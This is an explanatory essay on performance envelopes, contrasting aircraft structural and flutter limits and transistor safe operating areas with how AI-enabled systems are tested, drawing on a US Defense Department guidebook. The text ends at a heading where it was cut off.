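# Performance envelopes for AI-enabled systems and for physical systems

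## What a performance envelope is and what it is for

A performance envelope is the set of conditions within which someone has stated, based on evidence, that a system performs acceptably. For an aircraft, it might specify a range of altitudes, a range of cruising speeds and the weather in which crews may fly. For a gun that fires at targets out of sight, it might specify the shortest and longest range, the precision required and the highest rate of fire. Both examples come from the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is for government teams that test AI-enabled systems.

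The term comes from aviation. In the strict sense, an aircraft's envelope includes only the conditions for which someone has shown that the aircraft behaves well enough. People also use the term loosely for everything an aircraft can physically do, which is a larger range. For example, a light aircraft can go faster in a dive than its engine could push it in level flight, but reaching that speed is no evidence that its wings will withstand it.

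### Who uses an envelope

Designers use an envelope as a target. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *14 C.F.R. § 25.333 Flight maneuvering envelope* requires the structure of a large aeroplane to be strong enough at each combination of airspeed and load factor (lift divided by weight) on and within the boundaries of a diagram. The manufacturer must also use the same diagram when working out the structural limits for pilots.

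The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.21 Proof of compliance* requires a manufacturer to show compliance at each appropriate combination of weight and centre of gravity in the range it wants to certify. Both vary continuously with fuel, baggage and passengers, so there are infinitely many combinations and the manufacturer can fly only some of them. The rule therefore requires it to investigate every probable combination only where compliance cannot be "reasonably inferred" from the combinations already investigated. The rule also allows calculation in place of flying, if the calculations are based on test results and are equally accurate.

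Operators need to know when to stop. *§ 91.9 Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires anyone flying a civil aircraft to keep to the limits in its flight manual, markings and placards. Pilots can obey such a rule only if the limits use quantities they can find out. *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations* and the rules that follow it, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), state limits in quantities such as airspeed, weight, altitude and outside air temperature.

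### Five properties of a useful envelope

Five properties of a good envelope follow from what the designer, the tester and the operator each must do with it, although these rules give no general list of such properties.

1. The envelope uses few variables, and the operator can observe all of them. A limit on a quantity that nobody can read in time cannot tell anyone when to stop.
2. Behaviour is acceptable at every point inside. The strength rule covers each combination within the boundary, so a wing that holds at 99 combinations in 100 fails it.
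3. Behaviour changes slowly enough for interpolation between test points, which means inferring what happens at an untested condition from tested conditions on either side.
4. Theory predicts the exceptions. Where behaviour does change abruptly, engineers know roughly where to expect it and can test more closely there or forbid the region.
5. There is a margin beyond the stated limit, so that a small overshoot does no harm.

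A short calculation connects the third property to the fourth. Suppose a system needs a performance score of at least *T*, testers measure the score at conditions spaced a distance *d* apart, and the score can change by no more than *L* per unit of distance. Any condition between two tests is within *d*/2 of the nearer one, so its score can be at most *Ld*/2 below the score measured there. If every test gives at least *T* + *Ld*/2, the whole range is acceptable. For example, if the required score is 90, tests are 1,000 metres of altitude apart, and the score changes by at most 2 points per 1,000 metres, then a score of 91 at each test altitude is enough for all the altitudes between.

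By the same formula, abrupt behaviour requires more tests. If *L* is ten times larger, the tests must be ten times closer together to keep the same allowance. That takes about a hundred times as many tests with two variables and about a million times as many with six, which is another reason to use few variables.

Measurements at a finite number of points cannot establish *L* by themselves, because there could be a narrow dip in performance between two neighbouring points that none of the measurements would show. Someone has to know, from physics or from long experience with similar machines, that there is no such dip. Interpolation therefore always depends on some theory, even when the tester does not write it down.

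A performance envelope can still be useful with an unsafe region inside it, if people know where that region is. Helicopters have combinations of low height and low speed from which a pilot may be unable to land safely after an engine failure. Under the rule on flight manuals, this is a prohibited range, but a pilot may pass through it briefly when using a heliport built over water if the helicopter has floats or similar gear and could ditch safely. This works because the range has known limits in height and speed, both of which the pilot can read.

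Speed limits show what a margin involves. EASA requires a large aeroplane's maximum operating speed to be far enough below its design dive speed, which the aeroplane is also designed for, that accidentally exceeding the dive speed is "highly improbable". The evidence therefore covers higher speeds than crews are permitted to fly. Similarly, the US icing rule requires some aeroplanes, including those with a maximum take-off weight under 60,000 pounds, to meet many of the flight requirements even in severe icing for which the manufacturer does not seek certification. The purpose is to ensure that a crew that strays into such icing can get out.

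### What a learned component is

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules that turn an input into an output, whereas in a learned component, a training process fits those rules to data. The developers choose a mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the training process searches for parameter values that give good answers on a large collection of examples, called the training data.

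Suppose a component reports whether a photograph shows a truck. To build it, people first label thousands of photographs as "truck" or "no truck". The component guesses, a formula (the objective function) scores the guesses against the labels, and a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the score. The developers check progress on validation data, which are photographs the component is not learning from at the time, and stop when the score there no longer rises. They then run the finished component on a test set, which they put aside at the start and have used for nothing else. According to the Department of Defense, the test set is typically 10 to 30 percent of the data. It is meant to expose overfitting, in which the component has learned accidental features of its training examples that do not hold for new ones.

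The Department puts the number of parameters at hundreds of millions for image-processing components and at billions for some language models. An aerodynamicist can say how a wing's area affects lift, but usually nobody can say what one parameter of a trained image classifier does, so inspecting the parts does little to help predict how the whole system behaves.

A distribution is the mix of inputs, meaning how often each kind of case occurs and which kinds occur together. If nine in ten of the test photographs show trucks in daylight, the test score mostly reflects performance in daylight. The score predicts performance in use only to the extent that the mix in use resembles the mix in the test. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a review of testing in the Department of the Air Force,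 says that deployed models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data, such as an unfamiliar object, and to behave in ways that nobody anticipated.

Unlike a performance envelope, a test score does not specify the conditions under which a system performs well. If a classifier is right on 98 percent of its test set, that figure does not show which inputs it gets wrong. The errors might all be on photographs taken at dusk, which an operator could avoid, or they might be scattered among photographs that look to a person just like the ones the classifier gets right.

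### The component and the system around it

A learned component is usually part of a larger system. The truck classifier needs a camera to supply images and software or a person to act on its output. Its failures may or may not cause the whole system to fail. The Department of Defense notes that a model sometimes performs worst in conditions that rarely occur in operation, where the risk is tolerable, and sometimes at moments critical to the mission.

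A component can also do well by its own measure while the system it belongs to is useless. The Department imagines a detector that samples the air for chemical weapons, and whose makers earn a bonus for a high detection rate. The detector is then trained with such a heavy penalty for missed attacks that false alarms multiply, perhaps until no unit can work with it. In the definition of an envelope, "acceptably" therefore has to mean acceptable to the people who will use the whole system.

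Parts in combination can behave in ways that none of them does alone, which engineers call emergent behaviour. The Department's example is a voice line with a delay, on which two people keep starting to talk at the same moment and then both fall silent. Designers can also add a part to improve the whole. In AI, for example, run-time assurance adds a simpler, trusted monitor that overrides a complex component before it crosses a safety limit. Similarly, some aircraft have long needed an automatic stability system to handle acceptably, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires the manufacturer to show that this system meets separate rules.

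### The claim that learned components break the method

In section 2.2.1.4 of its guidebook, the Department of Defense contrasts physical systems with learned models. It argues that the envelope of a physical system is typically well defined. A few limits describe it, and behaviour within them generally changes smoothly and fairly slowly. The exceptions are familiar. The performance of aircraft and shells can change rapidly near Mach 1, the speed of sound, and engineers expect this from physics. Research on human users has established that two-way voice communication becomes sharply less usable as end-to-end delay approaches 200 milliseconds.

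The Department adds that in many common kinds of learned model, a small change of input can cause a sudden large change of output, which it calls brittleness. Unacceptable performance may therefore occur intermittently throughout the "parameter space of interest" (here the range of operating conditions, not the fitted numbers inside the model), rather than only at its outer edge. In most cases no physical or empirical theory predicts where the equivalents of Mach 1 and 200 milliseconds will be, so testers have to find the bad regions and describe them briefly enough for an operator to use.

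If this is right, it weakens all five properties. Without a bound on how fast behaviour changes, tests at separate points no longer show what happens between them, so nobody can claim acceptable behaviour at every point. A margin offers little protection when the nearest failure may lie inside the limit. The choice of variables also becomes doubtful, because a colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is three million numbers, and an operator who can observe "dusk, light rain" cannot observe the particular arrangement of pixels on which the classifier goes wrong. Tests become harder to repeat, too. The aviation rule asks test crews only to hold weight, wind and speed within tolerances, which is enough when small deviations have small effects. The Department warns that with a brittle model, a tester may be unable to reproduce a result because no one can recreate the input exactly enough.

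According to the guidebook, comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components because it depends on describing the envelope, interpolating between test points and extrapolating beyond the tested region. Requiring extrapolation is strange, since aviation doesn't give pilots extrapolated limits. Under the EASA rules, the limits for altitude, temperature, wind and runway slope stop at the extremes at which the manufacturer has shown compliance. The argument is stronger on change over time. An aircraft's evidence applies to one approved type, whereas developers may keep retraining a learned component, and each retraining produces a somewhat different component to test.

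The claim is working guidance. The Department of Defense presents the guidebook as the current consensus of its testers and expects to revise it. Jordan and Sparrow (2025) announced a second edition, with more on generative AI and mathematical proof, in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a webinar from the Institute for Defense Analyses. On its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the responsible office makes the milder claim that comprehensive testing is "very challenging" and says that formally approved policy does not yet exist.

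There are reasons to question the contrast. Section 2.2.1.4 cites no measurements for either half, and it qualifies its claims with "typically", "generally", "many commonly used" techniques and "most cases". Its examples are also unequal, because it compares whole aircraft and weapons, including all their protective equipment, with a model's raw response to its input. Researchers found the 200-millisecond threshold by studying people on delayed lines, not by deriving it from a law of physics or a full account of how conversation works in the brain. A dependable empirical rule about where failures occur would also be enough for learned components, even if nobody could derive it from the parameters.

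## How an aircraft's envelope is specified

The Department of Defense's contrast between physical systems and learned models depends on physical envelopes being well defined. The structural envelope of a large aeroplane is a good test of this, because the law defines each edge. Engineers draw the envelope as a graph of airspeed (V) against load factor (n), called the V-n diagram.

In steady level flight, lift equals weight, so the load factor is 1, or 1 g. In a level turn banked at 60 degrees, the wings carry twice the aeroplane's weight, so the load factor is 2 g. A negative load factor means the lift acts downwards, as it does when a pilot pushes the nose down sharply.

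Suppose an aeroplane has a maximum take-off weight of 20,000 pounds and stalls at 100 knots in level flight. Its envelope diagram has a curved left edge, a flat top edge, a vertical right edge and a bottom edge that slopes at one end.

### The stall curve

The lift of a wing is ½ρV²SC, where ρ is the air density, V the airspeed, S the wing area and C the lift coefficient. C depends mainly on the angle at which the wing meets the air, and rises with that angle up to a maximum. If the angle increases further, the wing stalls: the airflow separates from it and lift drops. Because C has a maximum, the greatest lift available is proportional to V².

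At the stall speed VS, the greatest available lift just equals the weight, so n = 1. At any other speed, the highest load factor the wing can produce is

n = (V/VS)²

In the example, the wing can produce enough lift for at most 1 g at 100 knots, 2.25 g at 150 knots and 4 g at 200 knots. No rule is needed to keep pilots from crossing this edge in steady flight, because the wing cannot produce the lift required.

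The diagram uses equivalent airspeed, the speed at which air of standard sea-level density would press on the aeroplane as hard as the actual air does. This removes the air density, ρ, from the calculation, so roughly the same curve applies at every altitude until the aeroplane nears the speed of sound.

### The load limits and the corner

The top edge is the positive limit load factor. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.337 Limit maneuvering load factors* gives the lowest value that the manufacturer of a large aeroplane may normally use:

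n = 2.1 + 24,000/(W + 10,000)

W is the design maximum take-off weight in pounds. The limit must be at least 2.5 g and need not exceed 3.8 g. For the 20,000-pound aeroplane, 24,000/30,000 is 0.8, so the limit is 2.9 g. The 2.5 g floor applies from 50,000 pounds upwards, so airliners of 100,000 and 800,000 pounds have the same minimum.

This formula is a regulatory choice rather than a law of physics, and regulators set limits to suit how people will fly the machine. An older version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 23.337 Limit maneuvering load factors* used the same formula for ordinary small aeroplanes but required 4.4 g for the utility category and 6 g for aerobatics. For large helicopters, *§ 29.337 Limit maneuvering load factor*, in the online edition of the same regulations (eCFR), requires a range from 3.5 to −1.0, or a narrower one if the manufacturer shows that pilots are extremely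 unlikely to exceed it. Physical envelopes are therefore well defined partly because people choose the limits first and then build a structure strong enough to meet them.

The stall curve meets the 2.9 g line at about 170 knots, where (V/100)² = 2.9. Below this corner, a pilot who pulls back too hard stalls the wing before the load reaches the limit, but above it the wing can produce more lift than the limit allows. eCFR's *§ 25.335 Design airspeeds* requires the design manoeuvring speed, VA, to be at least VS√n, which is the speed at the corner. A manufacturer may choose a higher VA, but at that speed the load can exceed the limit before the wing stalls.

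The corner speed falls as weight falls. At 15,000 pounds, the same aeroplane stalls at about 87 knots, because the wing has less to lift, and it reaches 2.9 g at about 147 knots. The speed above which the pilot can exceed the load limit before the wing stalls is therefore lower in the lighter aeroplane.

The bottom edge is the negative limit. The rule for large aeroplanes requires it to be at least as severe as −1 g up to the design cruising speed, VC, and then to change linearly to zero at the design dive speed, VD. If the limit is −1 g at a VC of 240 knots and VD is 300 knots, the limit at 270 knots is −0.5 g.

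### The speed limit and gusts

VD is the right-hand edge. A manufacturer can satisfy the rule by making VC no more than 80 percent of VD, as in the example. It can also use a smaller gap if that gap covers a prescribed upset, in which an aeroplane flying steadily at VC is disturbed and descends for 20 seconds along a path 7.5 degrees below its original one before the pilot pulls up at 1.5 g. Near sea level, gravity alone would add about 50 knots in that time, minus the speed lost to increasing drag. The gap must also allow for sudden changes in the wind, instrument errors and differences between airframes.

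Gusts put loads on an aeroplane even if the pilot does nothing, because rising air changes the angle at which the wing meets the flow. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.341 Gust and turbulence loads* (2012) therefore prescribes a family of gusts with the shape

U = (Uds/2)(1 − cos(πs/H))

Here, U is the speed of the gust after the aeroplane has flown a distance s into it, Uds is its peak speed and H is the distance to the peak. The gust builds up smoothly over H, then dies away over the same distance. At VC, the reference speed for the peak is 56 feet per second at sea level, 44 at 15,000 feet and 26 at 50,000 feet. At VD, the reference speeds are half these.

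The manufacturer must try enough values of H between 30 and 350 feet to find the worst one for each load on the structure. Peak speed varies with the sixth root of H, so the shortest gust peaks at about two-thirds the speed of the longest. The requirement covers the worst case only within a family of gusts that the regulator has chosen.

### Limit load, ultimate load and the points in between

The 2.9 g limit is the highest load that engineers expect in service, and the structure must be stronger than that. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.305 Strength and deformation* (2010) and the rules printed beside it define two levels:

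- At limit load, the structure must suffer no harmful permanent deformation, and any bending must not interfere with safe operation.
- At ultimate load, which is normally limit load multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5, the structure must hold for at least three seconds without failing. It may bend permanently.

In the example, the ultimate load is 2.9 × 1.5 = 4.35 g. If the aircraft weighs 20,000 pounds, its wings must carry 58,000 pounds without harmful permanent bending and 87,000 pounds without breaking.

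Even with the safety factor, a pilot could overload the structure at a speed well inside the envelope. The structure has to survive 4.35 g. By the stall formula, the wing can produce that load at about 209 knots and 5.76 g at 240 knots, so a pilot who pulled hard enough above 209 knots could exceed it. The speed and the load factor must therefore both stay within their limits.

The law requires strength everywhere "on and within" the boundary, but for steady manoeuvres the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.333* (2002) and the rule before it direct manufacturers to investigate a short list of points on the boundary, labelled A to I. Checking so few points is largely justified because, at a given speed and weight, pulling harder puts more load on the wing, so a wing that holds at 2.9 g will also hold at 2 g.

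However, a manufacturer must still show strength for each critical loading condition, and it may rely on calculation only for kinds of structure where experience has shown the method to be reliable. If it builds an aeroplane in a new way, it may have to use physical tests instead.

The diagram also covers only one combination of conditions, such as fuel load and flap setting. Manufacturers must consider every fuel load from empty to full, partly because the weight of fuel in the wings counteracts lift, so the wings can bend more when the tanks are empty. Extending the flaps gives a smaller envelope, with a positive limit of 2 g.

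### The flutter clearance

Flutter, as well as strength, limits an aeroplane's speed. At high speed, airflow can feed energy into the bending and twisting of a wing or tail, making each oscillation larger than the last. This can destroy an aeroplane that is strong enough for every steady load.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the US airworthiness rules, explains its flutter rule, § 25.629, in *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024). A manufacturer plots VD against altitude and enlarges the resulting boundary by 15 percent in equivalent airspeed. The aeroplane must be free from flutter everywhere inside the enlarged boundary. In the example, VD is 300 knots, so the aeroplane must be free from flutter up to 345 knots. Since air pressure on the structure grows with the square of speed, the 15 percent margin in speed is a margin of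 about 32 percent in pressure.

The clearance applies to every combination of fuel and payload, every engine setting and every normal combination of automatic controls. It also applies with ice on unprotected surfaces if the aeroplane has approval to fly in icing. After failures, the boundary is smaller. At each altitude, it is the faster of the VD boundary and a line that starts 15 percent above VC. In the example, that line would be at 276 knots, which is below VD, so the VD boundary applies. The manufacturer may ignore a combination of failures only if it is extremely improbable, which the FAA quantifies as less than one in a billion per flight hour. If the aeroplane relies on its controls to prevent flutter, the manufacturer must consider some combinations, such as the loss of two hydraulic systems, whatever their calculated probability.

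The Code of Federal Regulations also requires a proper margin of stability at all speeds up to VD, with no sharp drop in stability as the aeroplane approaches that speed. An aeroplane that behaved well up to VD and then became unstable almost at once would not meet this requirement. The law therefore requires some of the smoothness that makes interpolation safe.

These margins came from experience as well as theory. In 1931, the US rule forbade any sign of flutter in any flight condition. In the mid-1940s, regulators introduced a speed factor of 1.2, drawing on research by the Army Air Corps. In 1964, they required the whole aeroplane to stay free of flutter after any single failure. They later added combinations of failures because service experience had shown that covering single failures was not enough.

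### From design limits to flight-manual limits

Pilots fly by a few speeds that the manufacturer derives from the edges of the V-n diagram, not by the diagram itself. Each speed is at or below the matching design speed.

| Design speed | In the example | Limit for the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvring speed, VA | 170 knots | Manoeuvring speed, no higher than VA |
| Cruising speed, VC | 240 knots | Maximum operating speed, no higher than VC |
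| Dive speed, VD | 300 knots | None; it provides the margin above the maximum operating speed |
| Flap speed, VF | Depends on the flap setting | Flap extended speed, no higher than VF |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.1507 Maneuvering speed* (2024) and its neighbouring rules set the manoeuvring and flap limits. *Sec. 25.1583* of the same code requires the manual to state that crews may not deliberately exceed the maximum operating speed in climb, cruise or descent, unless authorised to do so for flight testing or pilot training.

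A manufacturer may lower a design speed when turning it into a cockpit limit. VA is an equivalent airspeed, but the cockpit instrument shows calibrated airspeed, which is slightly different. The FAA's *Maneuvering Speed Limitation Statement* (2010) explains that a manufacturer may therefore publish a calibrated speed that is no higher than VA at any altitude. This excludes a small part of the envelope so that the pilot can read the limit directly from the instrument.

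The minimum margin between VC and VD must also separate the maximum operating speed from the highest speed that test pilots have demonstrated, according to the FAA's advisory report *Topic 31 VDF/MDF vs. VD/MD Recommendation Report*. Some modern aeroplanes have automatic protection that stops even test pilots from reaching the intended speed. Manufacturers and authorities have interpreted the rule differently in such cases, so even this long-established envelope has a limit whose definition is in dispute.

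### Envelopes with grades

The strength rules have only two outcomes, pass and fail. How well an aircraft handles is more a matter of degree, and the US military flying-qualities specification MIL-F-8785C, issued in 1980 and since replaced, used three levels:

- Level 1: the aircraft is clearly adequate for the task.
- Level 2: the pilot can still do the task, but with more effort or poorer results.
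- Level 3: the pilot can control the aircraft safely, but the effort is excessive or the results are inadequate.

It also used three envelopes, one inside another, each with boundaries in speed, altitude and load factor. The operational envelope contains the conditions the mission requires. The service envelope extends to the limits of the aircraft, whatever the mission. The permissible envelope contains every condition that is both possible and allowed.

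| Envelope | With everything working | Chance of Level 2 after failures | Chance of Level 3 after failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Level 1 | Less than 1 in 100 flights | Less than 1 in 10,000 flights |
| Service | Level 2 | No separate limit | Less than 1 in 100 flights |
| Permissible | Pilot can return readily and safely to the service envelope | No separate limit | No separate limit |

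For a fleet that makes 10,000 flights a year within the operational envelope, the specification allows fewer than 100 flights at Level 2 after a failure and fewer than one at Level 3. It thus lets performance decline towards the edges of the envelope and after failures, but limits how far and how often. For a system whose performance declines gradually, this works better than a single boundary.

The levels also depend on the task. The specification has separate categories for rapid manoeuvring and precise tracking, for gradual manoeuvres such as cruising, and for take-off and landing. Even these categories can be too broad. The A-10 attack aircraft appeared to meet the requirements for the category that includes ground attack, and pilots rated it Level 1 in tests with a straight-in approach to the target. That task was gentler than a realistic attack, in which pilots rolled at more than 90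 degrees per second, pulled about 4.5 g and had little more than two seconds to track the target. The aircraft's flying qualities in the realistic attack were unsatisfactory until engineers made fairly small changes to the control system.

### Flight 587 and a condition that pilots did not know

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300, crashed shortly after take-off from New York, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground. Its vertical stabiliser, the fixed part of the upright tail, had broken off in flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the first officer's unnecessary and excessive rudder inputs had produced loads above the ultimate design load. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) examines flight at or below the design manoeuvring speed as one of several safety issues.

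According to the FAA, the design rules did not cover several inputs in one axis, or inputs in more than one axis at a time, at any speed. Many pilots nevertheless believed that below VA they could move the controls however they liked without damaging the aeroplane. The V-n diagram is based on symmetrical manoeuvres such as pull-ups. The first officer had made five alternating rudder inputs, but the rule for the tail covered a single full input, as the FAA's *Yaw Maneuver Conditions* (2022) explains.

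The order of the inputs matters because the load on the tail depends on how the aeroplane is already moving. Full rudder swings the nose to one side, and air then strikes the tail at an angle and pushes against the turn. If the pilot reverses the rudder at that moment, the rudder and the angled airflow push the tail in the same direction. The aeroplane swings back and overshoots further on the other side, where another reversal produces a still higher load. The V-n diagram doesn't show the sideways angle or the previous inputs, so the tail could break while the aeroplane was at an apparently safe point on the diagram.

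The wording of flight manuals encouraged the mistake. The old statement limited full rudder and aileron to speeds below VA. This was a necessary condition for safety, but pilots took it to mean that full control was always safe below VA.

The A300-600's rudder design also made the error easier to make. The NTSB found that light pedal forces and small pedal movements left the aircraft susceptible to hazardous inputs at higher speeds (published by the FAA, 2022). It counted both this design and parts of the airline's training programme as contributing factors. The missing condition was therefore one of several causes, but it helps explain why pilots didn't recognise the danger.

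The FAA first changed the manual by requiring, for new designs since 2010, a warning that rapid and large alternating inputs may break the structure at any speed, including below the manoeuvring speed. When a member of the public objected that a pilot cannot know what "rapid and large" means, the FAA answered that the ordinary dictionary meanings were clear enough. The objection has some force because no instrument shows a pilot this limit, as one does for speed.

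Training and new wording did not eliminate dangerous rudder reversals. In 2008, after manufacturers and airlines had begun warning pilots, the crew of Air Canada Flight 190 made four reversals and exceeded the limit load by 29 percent. An FAA-sponsored survey found that many pilots remained unaware of the danger after specific training. There had also been warnings before Flight 587. Reversals produced 1.55 times the limit load on an Interflug aeroplane in 1991 and 1.53 times on another American Airlines flight in 1997. Both loads exceeded the ultimate load, and the tails survived only because they were stronger than required.

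In 2022, the FAA therefore changed the design requirement. A new type of large aeroplane with a powered rudder must now withstand a full pedal input followed by three full reversals, each made when the sideways angle is greatest. Airbus and Textron Aviation argued that one reversal would cover every known incident except Flight 587, that designing for three could add weight, and that better training would do more good. The FAA replied that loads keep growing after the first reversal but, according to manufacturers' data, grow little after the third. Because such events are rare, the agency treats the resulting load as an ultimate load and adds no safety factor.

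Regulators added the missing condition to the manual and, when pilots still violated it, required new aeroplanes to withstand such violations. Both steps were possible because investigators could identify the condition, which could not be found from the V-n diagram alone, and engineers could calculate its effect.

### The same pattern in a transistor

Electronic engineers use a similar diagram for power transistors. In a MOSFET, a common type of power transistor, the voltage on one terminal controls the current between two others. The MOSFET's safe operating area is a region on a graph of the voltage across those two terminals against the current between them.

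STMicroelectronics' *Low voltage MOSFET technology behavior in FBSOA* describes four ideal edges of a transistor's forward-biased safe operating area. The first is at low voltage, where the transistor's resistance limits the current, so the transistor cannot cross this edge, just as a wing cannot cross the stall curve. The other three are the maximum current the package can carry, the power at which the chip reaches its maximum temperature, and the voltage at which the transistor breaks down.

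The power limit also depends on temperature. Nexperia, a chip maker, relates it to the chip's maximum temperature, the temperature of its mounting and how readily heat escapes. Suppose the maximum is 175 °C and each watt warms the chip by 1 °C above its mounting. With the mounting at 25 °C, the chip can dissipate 150 watts, which is 5 amperes at 30 volts. With the mounting at 100 °C, it can dissipate only 75 watts, or 2.5 amperes at the same voltage. Published graphs generally assume surroundings at 25 °C, as Ahmad points out, so someone who overlooks the temperature in this example might allow twice the safe current.

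Real transistors have another limit that the ideal diagram omits. Under some conditions, a hot spot on the chip carries more current, which heats it further, until the device fails. onsemi, another manufacturer, warns that this can happen at a "supposedly safe" power level. Barr, writing for Texas Instruments, explains that engineers can easily calculate the other four limits from known properties of the device, but not this one. Nexperia checks the limit experimentally by holding the voltage constant and sending pulses of current through the transistor.

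## How a physical envelope is measured, and where smoothness fails

Engineers draw an aircraft's envelope before the aircraft has flown, so at first it is partly a prediction. Test crews check it by envelope expansion, in which they start in mild conditions and move outward in small steps, comparing prediction with measurement at each step. Flutter, for example, can break an aircraft within seconds, so testers have to anticipate it.

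### Envelope expansion step by step

Kehoe (1995), in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*, reviews this work for NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency. O'Connor, in *The Right Stuff for AI*, describes the wider method from his experience as a US Air Force flight test engineer. A typical programme runs as follows:

1. Engineers calculate how the structure will vibrate at each speed and altitude, and test flexible scale models in a wind tunnel.
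2. They shake the finished aircraft on the ground to check that it vibrates at the frequencies they calculated.
3. The crew taxis slowly, then fast, and makes a short first flight, often just a take-off, a circuit and a landing. O'Connor calls this region the "heart of the envelope", where testers have the most confidence in the design and its models.
4. On later flights, the pilot goes slightly faster and holds the new speed steady.
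5. The crew sets the structure vibrating, and engineers compare the response with the prediction.
6. If the two agree and the vibration dies away quickly enough, the engineers clear the next step. Otherwise they stop. One common rule is to stop when damping falls to 3 percent or the aircraft reaches the edge of the planned envelope.

Kehoe reports that clearing the basic envelope took 489 runs of the vibration equipment on the F-14 fighter and 177 on the Gulfstream III business jet. The most dangerous moments come while the aircraft is accelerating between test points, when engineers have no fresh damping figures and must judge from the raw sensor traces. Raising speed in small steps protects the crew only if damping falls noticeably at one test point before it reaches zero on the way to the next.

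### Measuring damping at safe speeds

Damping is the rate at which a vibration dies away. Testers often express it as a coefficient, *g*, such that each swing is e^(−πg) times the size of the one before. Each swing is about 17 percent smaller at *g* = 0.06 and about 9 percent smaller at 0.03. At zero the vibration stays the same size, and below zero it grows and the aircraft is in flutter.

The first formal flutter test took place in Germany in 1935. Von Schlippe shook an aircraft with a rotating off-centre weight at progressively higher airspeeds and plotted the size of the response against airspeed. The response grows very large as damping approaches zero, so he could estimate the flutter speed without reaching it. German testers used the method successfully until 1938, when a Junkers JU90 fluttered and crashed during a test. The probable causes were inadequate equipment for shaking the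 structure and inadequate instruments for recording its response.

Modern testers still shake the structure and measure its response, but a computer now calculates the damping within moments. The testers plot damping against speed and extend the trend to predict what will happen at the next test point.

Kehoe describes two cases where this worked. On a KC-135 tanker with experimental winglets, two vibrations at about 2.6 and 3.0 cycles per second began to interact as speed rose. Damping fell gradually, and the testers stopped in time. On an F-16 fighter carrying a particular load of missiles, bombs and fuel tanks, the vibration stayed limited in size, so the crew could safely fly to the point of zero damping. A straight line through the earlier measurements had predicted that point closely.

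A flight test may find no flutter only because nothing disturbed the structure in the right way. In a 1950s test, sharp rudder movements produced no flutter in a vertical tail, but small rockets then set it off at a speed 5 knots lower. In 1986, testers used control movements and ordinary turbulence to disturb a Transavia PL12 light aircraft in flight and found no flutter. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom shook violently. The earlier test had not shown that the tested speed was safe, because the disturbance was too weak.

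Kehoe calls the extrapolation "questionable" even with good measurements, because damping does not always follow a straight line. An aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots, and he doubts that current methods would give adequate warning of this between test points.

### The Zimmerman-Weissenburger flutter margin

In 1964, Zimmerman and Weissenburger proposed tracking the flutter margin, which falls more steadily than damping. *Application of Zimmerman Flutter-Margin Criterion to a Wind-Tunnel Model* (Bennett, 1982) explains their method and tests it.

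The method assumes that flutter involves two modes, or natural patterns of vibration, such as a wing's bending and twisting. At low speed, each mode has its own frequency. As speed rises, the air forces often bring the two frequencies closer together, until one motion can reinforce the other. The damping may still look adequate during this process, so a measure that includes the frequencies can give an earlier warning.

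If a vibration grows or shrinks as e^(λt), where *t* is time, then for two modes λ must satisfy

λ⁴ + A₃λ³ + A₂λ² + A₁λ + A₀ = 0

The four coefficients depend on the structure and the airflow. A nineteenth-century result, Routh's criterion, shows whether any solution grows without the need to solve the equation. The flutter margin comes from that criterion:

F = A₂(A₁/A₃) − (A₁/A₃)² − A₀

F is positive while the aircraft is stable and reaches zero when flutter begins. Testers can calculate it from the frequencies ω₁ and ω₂ and the decay rates β₁ and β₂ of the two modes. With r = ω² + β² for each mode, an equivalent form is

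F = β₁β₂ { [(r₂ − r₁)/(β₁ + β₂)]² + 4(β₁r₂ + β₂r₁)/(β₁ + β₂) }

If either vibration stops decaying, its β is zero and so is F. The squared term shrinks as the two frequencies converge, so F can fall before the damping does.

F is also a simple function of dynamic pressure, ½ρV², which sets the size of the air forces. If the air forces respond to the wing's motion without delay, the structure has no damping of its own, and air density is constant, then A₂ and the ratio A₁/A₃ change linearly with dynamic pressure, while A₀ is quadratic. F is therefore quadratic as well, so three exact measurements would fix the whole curve, and the theory rules out a narrow dip between them.

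The imaginary aeroplane from the previous section has a design dive speed of 300 knots and must be free from flutter up to 345 knots. The readings below are illustrative. They are scaled so that dynamic pressure is 100 at 300 knots and F is near 1 at zero airspeed.

| Airspeed (knots) | Dynamic pressure | Damping, *g* | Flutter margin, F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 64 | 0.060 | 0.600 |
| 270 | 81 | 0.062 | 0.494 |
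| 300 | 100 | 0.058 | 0.375 |

Between the first and last rows, F falls by 0.225 while dynamic pressure rises by 36, a drop of 0.00625 per unit. At that rate, F would fall the remaining 0.375 over another 60 units, reaching zero at a dynamic pressure of 160. Dynamic pressure grows with the square of speed, so the predicted flutter speed is 300 × √1.6, or about 379 knots, which is above the required 345. A straight line through the last two damping readings would instead put flutter at 735 knots.

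The prediction depends on accurate readings. If the last value of F were 0.40 instead of 0.375, a line through the first and last readings would give 393 knots, 14 knots higher.

Bennett applied the method to a model wing, mostly using calculated frequencies and damping. At Mach 0.6 (six-tenths of the speed of sound), the damping curve changed direction and then dropped to instability at a dynamic pressure between 130 and 155 pounds per square foot. F was a much better predictor than damping because it followed a nearly straight line from about 80 pounds per square foot upwards.

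Bennett's results also show how the method can fail. A simplified version that used only the frequencies overestimated the dynamic pressure at flutter by 30 percent at Mach 0.9. That error would use up nearly all of the 32 percent pressure margin that the flutter rule provides. When he used measured values for the first mode, the scatter at pressures below 80 was too great for any prediction. He also notes a report that F did not follow a straight line near flutter, perhaps because more modes were involved than the two the theory assumes.

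### Extrapolation in the regulations

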